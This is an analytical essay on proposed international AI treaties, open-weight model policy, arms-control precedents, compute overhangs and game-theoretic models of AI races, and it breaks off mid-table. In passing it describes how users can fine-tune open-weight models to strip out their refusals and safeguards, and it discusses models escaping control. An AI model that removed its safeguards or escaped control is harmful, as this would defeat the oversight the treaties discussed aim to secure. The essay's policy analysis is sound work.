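A university in Nairobi or a small company in Lyon can get advanced AI without waiting for a benefit-sharing agreement. It can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) are public, run it on its own or rented chips, and adapt it to local needs. Critics fear that a treaty aimed at a few enormous training runs would eventually end this, and would then restrict what researchers may publish. They think this would happen even if companies had not shaped the rules for profit, because even honest officials would have to keep extending a limit on training to make it hold.

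### How a limit on training spreads

If an AI safety institute finds that a model on a company's own servers is dangerous, the company can cut off its users, add safeguards or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because people all over the world have copies and can train them further to remove the safeguards. A pause on development would leave those copies running. States that want to stop dangerous models therefore have to test models before anyone publishes the weights, and need the power to forbid publication.

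Research comes next. A published training method helps everyone who builds the next model, and better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI lets people keep up to 16 top-end chips outside monitored facilities. By their figures, 16 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level above which they would ban training. Few people would keep a secret project going for two years. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is the rate they use, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after

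log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and the same 16 chips could then train it in a week. At the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimated, it would take about 2.6 years to reach that point.

Progress can also come in jumps, which give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. If methods keep improving, states must either lower the threshold until inspectors are monitoring home computers or slow the research. Scher and colleagues choose to slow the research because they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

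MIRI and its critics largely agree on this reasoning, but MIRI uses it to justify restricting research, while the critics use it to reject the treaty. It is a strong argument against anyone who promises only a small, permanent limit on training. It is much weaker against a pause that only has to last a year, because methods improve less in that time.

### What the MIRI agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues wrote out their restrictions in full, so it is possible to see what a durable limit would involve.

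| Activity | Treatment under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Running existing models, including open-weight ones | Allowed |
| Training existing models further | Allowed up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² |
| New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with listed techniques only, and with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling | Allowed and encouraged, unless it advances general abilities |
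| Research that would greatly improve general-purpose training or greatly reduce its compute | Monitored or banned |
| Methods for training superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds | Monitored or banned |
| Better AI chips, and better ways to make them | Monitored or banned |
| Funding, teaching or publishing banned research | Forbidden |
| Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology | Open to exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP |

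The agreement has no separate ban on publishing weights, so a developer who lawfully trained a model below the limit could still release it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and concede that nobody can stop people from using those. The agreement limits further training instead. It thus restricts scientific papers more than weights, which most defenders of open models would not expect from a treaty.

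To enforce the research rules, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The number of people affected depends on which researchers the officials decide to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

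How much research a treaty restricts depends heavily on its wording. A parallel MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, covers any improvement to frontier training methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, as well as training methods suited to consumer hardware and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would also let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. A student who found a slightly cheaper way to train a chatbot would be doing restricted research under that draft, whereas the agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict such work only if the improvement were dramatic. Under both texts, if waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change what counts as restricted research for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

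Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. They answer the charge that such measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence.

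The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give the institutes powers over particular models, so it can work without a list of forbidden ideas. The drawback is having to keep lowering the compute threshold as methods improve.

The treaty's security audits are also hard to reconcile with open models, since a developer cannot both guard its weights against theft and post them online. To approve such a release, an institute would have to decide that the model was harmless and that theft therefore didn't matter. Its approval would in effect be a licence to publish.

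### Kapoor and Narayanan on escalation

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute concerns misuse and the American government, not treaties, but it contains the most careful version of the fear that restrictions will spread. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

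- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that someone expects and not harms that have occurred or that someone has demonstrated.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A rule on releases falls on the company that makes a tool, although the criminal is someone else.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

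These are matters of degree, and an intervention can be extraordinary without having all three. The more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

MIRI's agreement clearly has the first mark, since it imposes restrictions before any finding of danger. A conditional treaty has less of it, because only the audits come before such a finding. Whether the second mark applies depends on the danger. If a terrorist misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible. If the model itself escapes control, the developer built the thing that did the harm, so a rule aimed at developers targets the right people. A treaty that legislatures debate and ratify largely avoids the third mark, although the thirty-day power in MIRI's agreement to redraw the limits on research looks rather like an emergency decree.

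Kapoor and Narayanan have few objections to the first steps. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips modest. They object more to attempts to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation altogether. Open-weight models are at most a few months behind the frontier, they write, so a government attempting this would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable closed models. It would have to license releases, and officials would soon be deciding which research people may share. International controls on nuclear weapons could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, and they did not need rebuilding every few years. In their view, AI has no such physical bottleneck, and other powerful digital technologies will follow it.

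Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries? If supporters cannot say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect those demands to grow.

Kapoor and Narayanan's slippery-slope argument is stronger than many because it identifies what would push a government to the next step. Each gain in efficiency makes the existing rule less effective, which gives the government a reason to tighten it. Even their most remote-sounding example resembles a provision in the MIRI draft, which would monitor researchers' whereabouts. But a government could also let the rule lapse after it has delayed an ability's spread for a while, so the argument is most persuasive against people who want to prevent that spread permanently.

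### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

For much of the 1990s, the United States treated encryption software as a weapon. Fearing that criminals would use it to hide from the police, officials controlled its export, proposed that manufacturers build in a back door for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping.

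Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a warning about what states lose when they restrict a useful technology. Scher and colleagues cite the same export rules as a precedent for restricting research, and note that they held back private development of cryptography until 1996. Both readings are fair, because the rules slowed the spread of encryption for years but also caused harm that lasted after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted deliberately weak keys from the export era, which attackers could break.

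The comparison between encryption and AI has limits. Encryption mainly protects its users, and a government that allows it by mistake can still investigate crimes in other ways. Releasing a model that helped someone start a pandemic would be a much worse mistake. The United States also restricted software that programmers in other countries could write for themselves, whereas a treaty would try to bind those countries too.

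Their second precedent is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would punish a developer who gave a model to a known terrorist but would not restrict ordinary publication. It would do little about dangers that nobody intends, such as loss of control.

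The government retreated on encryption and Congress narrowed the bomb bill, so neither episode shows restrictions growing without end. Kapoor and Narayanan do mention a counterexample, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance. The better lesson from their two main precedents is that the first draft of such a rule tends to be too broad, and that it takes courts and legislatures to narrow it. A treaty could make narrowing harder, because a domestic court cannot rewrite an international obligation.

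Scher and colleagues rely more on the precedent of nuclear secrecy for their research ban. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works in 1979, the government sued to stop it and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. The rule still exists eighty years later, and physicists publish freely on most other subjects, which is evidence that a ban on a narrow area of research need not spread to the whole field. But the scarcity of uranium and plutonium has always helped limit who can build a nuclear weapon, whereas restrictions on AI training methods would have to depend more on secrecy alone. The line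 between weapons physics and the rest of physics is also clearer than any line between dangerous and ordinary machine learning.

### Howard's dislightenment and the test of marginal risk

The dispute over open models was already well developed in 2023. That July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to a proposal for licensing the most capable models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is, so the law should regulate what people do with it. He also argued that licensing would give a few companies and governments full access to the most powerful models, while everyone else could use only what they chose to offer. "Dislightenment" was Howard's word for undoing the Enlightenment, when knowledge and power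 spread beyond a small elite.

Howard's fear applies directly to the treaty drafts that exempt an international laboratory. It applies less to MIRI's agreement, under which nobody could lawfully build the more powerful model, so no new elite would have access to it.

In late October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, signed by LeCun, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and others. The signatories accepted that people can misuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Outside researchers find faults more easily when they can examine a model's weights. But public access and scrutiny do not always make a model safer, because finding a fault helps only if someone can fix it, and nobody can fix every copy of a published model.

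In a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure the disputed risks. Analysts would judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. They would name a specific threat, work out how large it already is and what defences exist, and gather evidence of what the open model adds. They would then assess how easily defenders could respond and state the remaining uncertainty.

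Suppose 100 people try to write a piece of malware, and 10 would succeed with existing tools but 12 would with a new open model. The new model's marginal risk is the two extra successes, or one if a software update would stop the other. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this full comparison, so the evidence was too limited to show how much risk open models added. They did think the added risk was considerable for fake sexual images.

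The test would help a treaty's institutes by stopping them from banning a model that merely repeats what is in a library. But it compares each model with what is already available, so each release raises the baseline for the next, and this flaw matters more as models improve. If ten models in a row each allow two more successes than the last, every release looks minor, yet together they allow 20 more. An institute could avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date. The test is also little help in assessing loss of control, because it was made for human misuse and there is no earlier technology to compare with a model that acts on its own.

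### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered measures against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nvidia organised an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the letter also defended learning from and building on existing technology as a long tradition in software.

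OpenAI's position changed quickly. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as agreeing that open models need more scrutiny, and cited David Sacks, an administration adviser, among those who warned of regulatory capture. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not.

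Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would be pointless as a safety measure, since terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. But these models may carry more risk than closed ones because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

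Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because in biology it could help attackers more. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei thought tests should settle such questions, and mentioned new training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

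Masnick (2026) replied in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The objection has some merit. If an open and a closed model both contain the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen, the closed model may pass a safety test because it refuses such requests and its developer watches for abuse, while the open one may fail because any user can remove the refusals. Applying one rule to both would then effectively ban open models above a certain ability, although the rule's text never mentions openness. That may be justified if the danger differs, but Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to an open model that fails.

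At a trade fair in Paris that June, LeCun also criticised the American government for blocking foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's closed models. In the speech, quoted in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026), LeCun compared the block to a ban on the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The block is a fair example of what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by an extraordinary intervention, though it was short. Lawfare reports that the models were available again on 1 July.

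On 22 November LeCun attacked Amodei in a post on X, quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). He wrote that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", to stay in control, and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". He was replying to a video of Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony, in which Amodei said that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, it is "entirely out of your hands". Amodei had not answered publicly when Faisal wrote three days later, but the July statement had already denied wanting a ban.

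GPT-2 is the best evidence for LeCun's side. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research leader, announced the model in February 2019 but at first released only a smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that researchers at Cornell University later tested how credible people found the model's text. A version with 774 million parameters scored 6.72 out of 10, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.91. Withholding the full version achieved very little once the 774-million version was public. This comparison of marginal risk counts against the people who had urged caution, but it is weak evidence about models that can break into computer networks and no evidence about Amodei's motives.

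LeCun expects that most people will soon get much of their information through AI assistants, and he wants those assistants to reflect many languages, cultures and values, as a varied press does. Open models let people outside a few American and Chinese companies build such assistants. A treaty that made open release impossible at the frontier would reduce that variety, a loss that safety tests would not measure.

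### Exemptions, time lags and protected research

Treaty advocates reply first that most open models would fall below the compute threshold, so a university that adapts a small model for medical records would never be inspected. That would be true when states sign, but each time they lowered the threshold, the exemption would cover fewer such users and fewer small companies. An exemption based on a model's ability would last longer. Developers could run a cheap standard test, and only models that scored above a set level would go to an institute, however little compute they had used.

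The second reply is that if open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, as the critics' own evidence suggests, institutes can study a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. Suppose the gap is six months, and the institutes need two months to test a new model and one to decide what to do. Defenders then have three months to repair vulnerable software before an equally capable open model appears, but they would have no time if the gap were three months. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, so the reply holds only if the institutes test and decide quickly.

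A pause makes the gap between closed and open models more of a problem. If the pause bound only closed developers, open developers would reach the same level within months and the pause would fail. Open developers might slow down as they approached the frontier, since they would have no stronger new model to distil. That would probably delay them, but nobody knows for how long.

Advocates also promise to protect safety research. Researchers outside the companies need open weights to look inside a model or to retrain it and see what changes. Under the MIRI agreement, they could still do both with existing models. By the agreement's figures, they could train one on 16 top-end chips for about a week without approval, or for about ten weeks with it, which is generous for most academic work.

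New safety methods are harder to protect, because above 10²² FLOP researchers could use only training techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include them. It is also not always clear which research is about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began partly as alignment research, but it also turned language models into useful chatbots and helped start the current race. An official in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as either protected safety work or a forbidden advance. The MIRI agreement allows exemptions, but a researcher would have to persuade a body whose decisions either the United States or China can veto.

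### Which designs can stop somewhere

The objection is decisive against a blanket ban on open weights, because a ban would remove thousands of harmless models to block a few dangerous ones and could not recall the dangerous ones already in circulation. No major treaty draft includes such a ban, and Amodei does not propose one.

Two designs that look moderate would also fail. A permanent cap on training compute with no limits on research would soon become ineffective as methods improved. A conditional treaty whose institutes test a model only after its release could work for closed models, but for open ones the findings would come too late to matter.

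MIRI's proposed agreement is logically consistent. Scher and colleagues saw the same problem as their critics and accepted the consequences. They also set limits on the restrictions, though the technical body could later change them. Whether the restrictions are justified depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, but the research rules would be more than a minor precaution, because they would bind scientists from the first day, whether or not any danger ever appeared. States could instead keep such rules dormant until a trigger was met, but everything published before then would remain public.

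A more limited conditional treaty best withstands the objection. Institutes would test the most capable models, open or closed, before release. They could delay a release for a fixed period if they showed that it added serious risk over a baseline set in advance. Governments would have to make a new decision to extend the delay, and the treaty would not restrict research papers or models below the ability threshold. These definite limits would address Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about where the restrictions stop. The treaty would not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long, so states that chose it would have to make use of the months of delay.

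## Races before, during and after a pause

A treaty gains time only if developers do not respond by building dangerous models sooner or somewhere else. Critics predict that developers will race to build models before the rules apply, then evade the rules or relocate while they are in force, and that AI capabilities will jump suddenly once a pause ends. Each prediction holds only under certain conditions, some of which the treaty's drafters control.

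### Sprinting before the rules apply

Climate economists have studied this problem most closely. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn coined the term "green paradox" for a climate policy that speeds up warming. Suppose a government announces a carbon tax that will start low and rise steeply. An oil company that earns $40 a barrel today and expects to earn $20 after the rise does better to pump now, as long as it still earns more than $20. If many companies pump sooner, the price of oil falls, people burn more of it, and emissions go up in the years before the tax takes full effect. Even a chance of a future tax gives companies some reason to do this.

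The effect occurs only if owners believe the announcement and can produce faster. One test comes from American limits on sulphur emissions, which Congress passed in 1990 but did not take effect until 1995. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found in 2014 that coal prices fell before the limits took effect, as Sinn's argument predicts. Power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but there was no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal. Market conditions and other regulations seem to have prevented the paradox.

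A frontier developer that expects a treaty has a reason to train models before the treaty makes them illegal to train. This incentive to hurry could be stronger than an oil owner's, because an owner can sell a barrel only once, while a developer can sell access to a model for years if the treaty exempts existing models, as MIRI's agreement does.

Something like this happened before the Washington Naval Conference of 1921. American negotiators opened the conference by proposing to scrap unfinished battleships, including Japan's *Mutsu*. Japan had commissioned it less than three weeks earlier, reportedly before the builders had quite finished, and refused to give it up. Under the compromise, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, in exchange for scrapping older ships.

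How much a laboratory could gain from a sprint depends on how much computing power it can redirect. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that gives half its computing power to building stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In this scenario, quadrupling the compute for building stronger models only doubles the speed of progress. A laboratory that moved all its safety compute to building stronger models would progress about 5% faster (the square root of 55/50). If it also cut off its customers, it would progress 41% faster but lose its revenue. A long sprint therefore looks unlikely, but a laboratory could afford a short one, and with a deadline close it might give up its safety research even for a 5% gain.

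### Effort that moves to what the treaty leaves out

Once a treaty is in force, a developer can avoid a pause by keeping its models just below the trigger, much as some French firms stay just below 50 employees to avoid rules that apply at that size. This is a success in itself, since the limit is meant to keep developers below it. But if ten developers are all just below the trigger, a single new training method could push them all past it at once, and the institutes would have to judge ten borderline models instead of one.

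Developers can also put their effort into whatever the trigger does not measure. The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicted that legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that use them more efficiently. Belrose also noted that existing models can improve without further training, so they could keep improving during a pause on training. A language model does better when it can produce several ideas, compare them and check its own work, and better chips make this cheaper.

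In one well-known arms control precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total battleship tonnage of five powers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard. By the end of 1928, Britain and Australia had laid down 15 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, and a conference in Geneva had broken down over cruisers. When the London treaty of 1930 finally capped heavy cruisers, Japan and the United States turned to building large cruisers with 6-inch guns.

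Historians who defend the Washington treaty compare the cruisers with the battleships that the powers would otherwise have built. The United States gave up most of a programme of 16 battleships and battlecruisers, and cruisers were smaller and cheaper. Navies needed new cruisers anyway, and Britain already had some of nearly 10,000 tons, which helps explain why negotiators settled on a 10,000-ton limit. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) credits much of the treaty's success to the accompanying political agreements about the Pacific.

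The second precedent is SALT I, the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers but not warheads. The United States then deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so 1,650 warheads counted as 550 launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads within the decade.

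SALT I did not cause the move to multiple warheads, since the United States had tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, before the agreement was signed. A better criticism is that the negotiators left them out of the agreement. The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration used the talks to cap numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, while it competed in technology, where the United States led. Similarly, a government might sign an AI treaty because it is strong in something the treaty does not cover.

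In both cases the rivals moved their competition to whatever remained legal, but neither case shows that the limit made the whole competition worse. The result depends largely on how dangerous the substitute is. Cruisers were less powerful than the battleships they replaced, whereas multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting because one missile could now destroy several of the enemy's. Moving AI researchers into medical tools during a pause would be a gain, but moving them into reinforcement learning on existing models could produce the systems the treaty was meant to prevent.

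### Work that moves abroad

Belrose expects a pause in some countries to push AI development into others. Illegal laboratories would stay in the pausing countries and rent computers abroad. The least careful researchers would work remotely for foreign employers, and governments outside the pause would try to attract investment, hoping to get ahead. Economists call the equivalent problem with carbon taxes "leakage", as when a steelworks closes in a country that taxes emissions and production grows in one that doesn't.

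This is mainly an argument against national pauses, because Belrose assumes that governments will not agree on an international one. Belrose would also oppose a global pause, on the ground that enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. Treaty advocates accept much of the argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

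Catching up may take longer than the size of the lead suggests, because followers copy from leaders and have less to copy once the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this. If *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, then

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

With *u* at about 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months after the leader stops. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and calculated the amount of copying they imply. Nobody has measured that amount directly. A follower that relies mainly on its own research would close the gap in little more than six months.

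After that, the country outside the pause is ahead, and it may be less careful. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. On that assumption, some domestic rules that make the leader's AI safer raise the total risk to the world, because they give the follower time to catch up when AI is already very capable. In a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, which offers some support for the worry about followers. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, so careful behaviour by one side may encourage it in the other.

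Relocation is much harder if both leading countries belong to the treaty. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and a developer that moved to a country without access to these chips would make little progress. Scher and colleagues also propose export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that stay outside. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty among democracies alone and fairly weak against one that includes the United States, China and the chip-making countries.

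### The jump when a pause ends

A compute overhang is computing power and methods that build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals in 2023 did not restrict chip research, because chips have so many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted a long pause all at once, developers could use all of that increase immediately.

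Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps. When progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested models to help align slightly better ones, and they have time to correct mistakes. After a jump, the new system may be far more capable than any that people have experience with.

The overhang could build up much faster than Belrose's figures imply, because companies also buy more chips and find better training methods. Assume that the total stock of hardware grows fourfold a year, the rate Gan uses, and that efficiency grows sixfold, as Epoch AI estimated. Neither rate is certain to continue, least of all during a pause. After *t* years,

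effective compute = 4ᵗ × 6ᵗ = 24ᵗ

Over two years, hardware increases 16-fold and efficiency 36-fold, so effective compute increases 576-fold. For comparison, training GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Effective compute would also have grown 576-fold in two years without a pause, but developers would have built and used models at the stages in between, such as 24-fold after one year. After a pause, they could skip those stages.

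The next table repeats the calculation with hardware held at its starting level and efficiency growing only twofold a year, which is also an assumption. The last column converts each jump into months of normal progress at 24-fold a year.

| During a two-year pause | Hardware | Efficiency | Effective compute | Months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limited | 16× | 36× | 576× | 24 |
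| Hardware capped | 1× | 36× | 36× | 14 |
| Research slowed | 16× | 4× | 64× | 16 |
| Both | 1× | 4× | 4× | 5 |

Capping hardware still leaves more than half the backlog, measured in months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically, even though researchers need chips for experiments. Caps 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025 might do so, but they would be much stricter than freezing the present stock of chips.

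The figure of 576 is probably too high for a real pause. Companies would buy fewer chips if they had no new models to train, and they would be using the chips they did buy to serve customers. Researchers also find some improvements only by training very large models, which the pause would forbid.

Governments could also lift the pause in stages. To clear a two-year backlog in two years, they would have to let effective compute grow 576-fold a year, so growth that normally takes twelve months would take six. That would still be fast, but far less abrupt than a single jump. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage it. As countries outside the pause caught up, pressure would grow to end it immediately, and the timing would depend more on politics than on safety research.

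In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that a faster restart does not always increase the danger. The model separates the risk of using a powerful AI, which builds up month by month, from the risk of training a more powerful one, which depends on the size of the advance. A laboratory that resumes with more compute spends less time at each later, more dangerous level. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it.

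However, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. The example begins when AI can automate software engineering and runs for 18 months at full speed. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory then spends the year-long pause holding a system that is already dangerous. A conditional treaty is designed to pause late, once a danger sign has appeared, so it would reduce the risk only if safety research were productive. Gan also assumes that an advance carries the same risk however quickly it happens. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, Belrose's worry applies again.

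Hardware growth also makes a pause harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long a follower that secretly resumed work would need to reach the leader's frozen position. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two, because it would have more chips by then. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond.

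Gan then uses an illustrative game to show when a country would gain by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but one that is caught in time ends up in the race, with 1.0. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is less than the payoff for complying once *p* exceeds about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they have to work harder as the available time shrinks. Under Gan's assumed costs, both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

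These payoffs are invented, and successful cheating might be worth less than Gan supposes. In the same scenario, a cheating follower overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower's temporary lead is worth the risk of cheating only if the follower can do something decisive with it.

### Two models of the race

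Game theorists have tried to work out when competition leads developers to neglect safety, and therefore when a rule might help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

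Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. The table gives results for μ = 1.

| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
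|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| *e* = 0.5, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility make disaster more likely. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. In a more recent model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more companies also shifts its resources towards speed, according to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

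Audits and test results let rivals see how close they are to each other, and in this model that knowledge usually makes them less careful. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. A treaty that left developers gathered just below its trigger, able to see each other's progress, could therefore make the race more dangerous if the treaty later collapsed. Institutes can reduce this problem by keeping detailed results confidential. The model leaves out enforcement, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than competition alone would make them.

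In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask more directly when regulation is a good idea. Developers in their model need *W* rounds to win a large prize, *B*, and earn a smaller benefit, *b*, in each round. A developer who cuts corners works *s* times as fast and avoids the cost of safety. But with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains, and in each round inspectors may catch it, in which case it loses that round's benefit. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

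When the prize is close and large, speed matters most. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two careless ones reach it *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so safety is better for the pair when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But a safe developer loses the whole prize to a careless rival, so developers come to prefer safety only at a higher risk, when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this boundary is 78%, compared with 33% for the earlier one.

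| Risk from cutting corners | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little or none |
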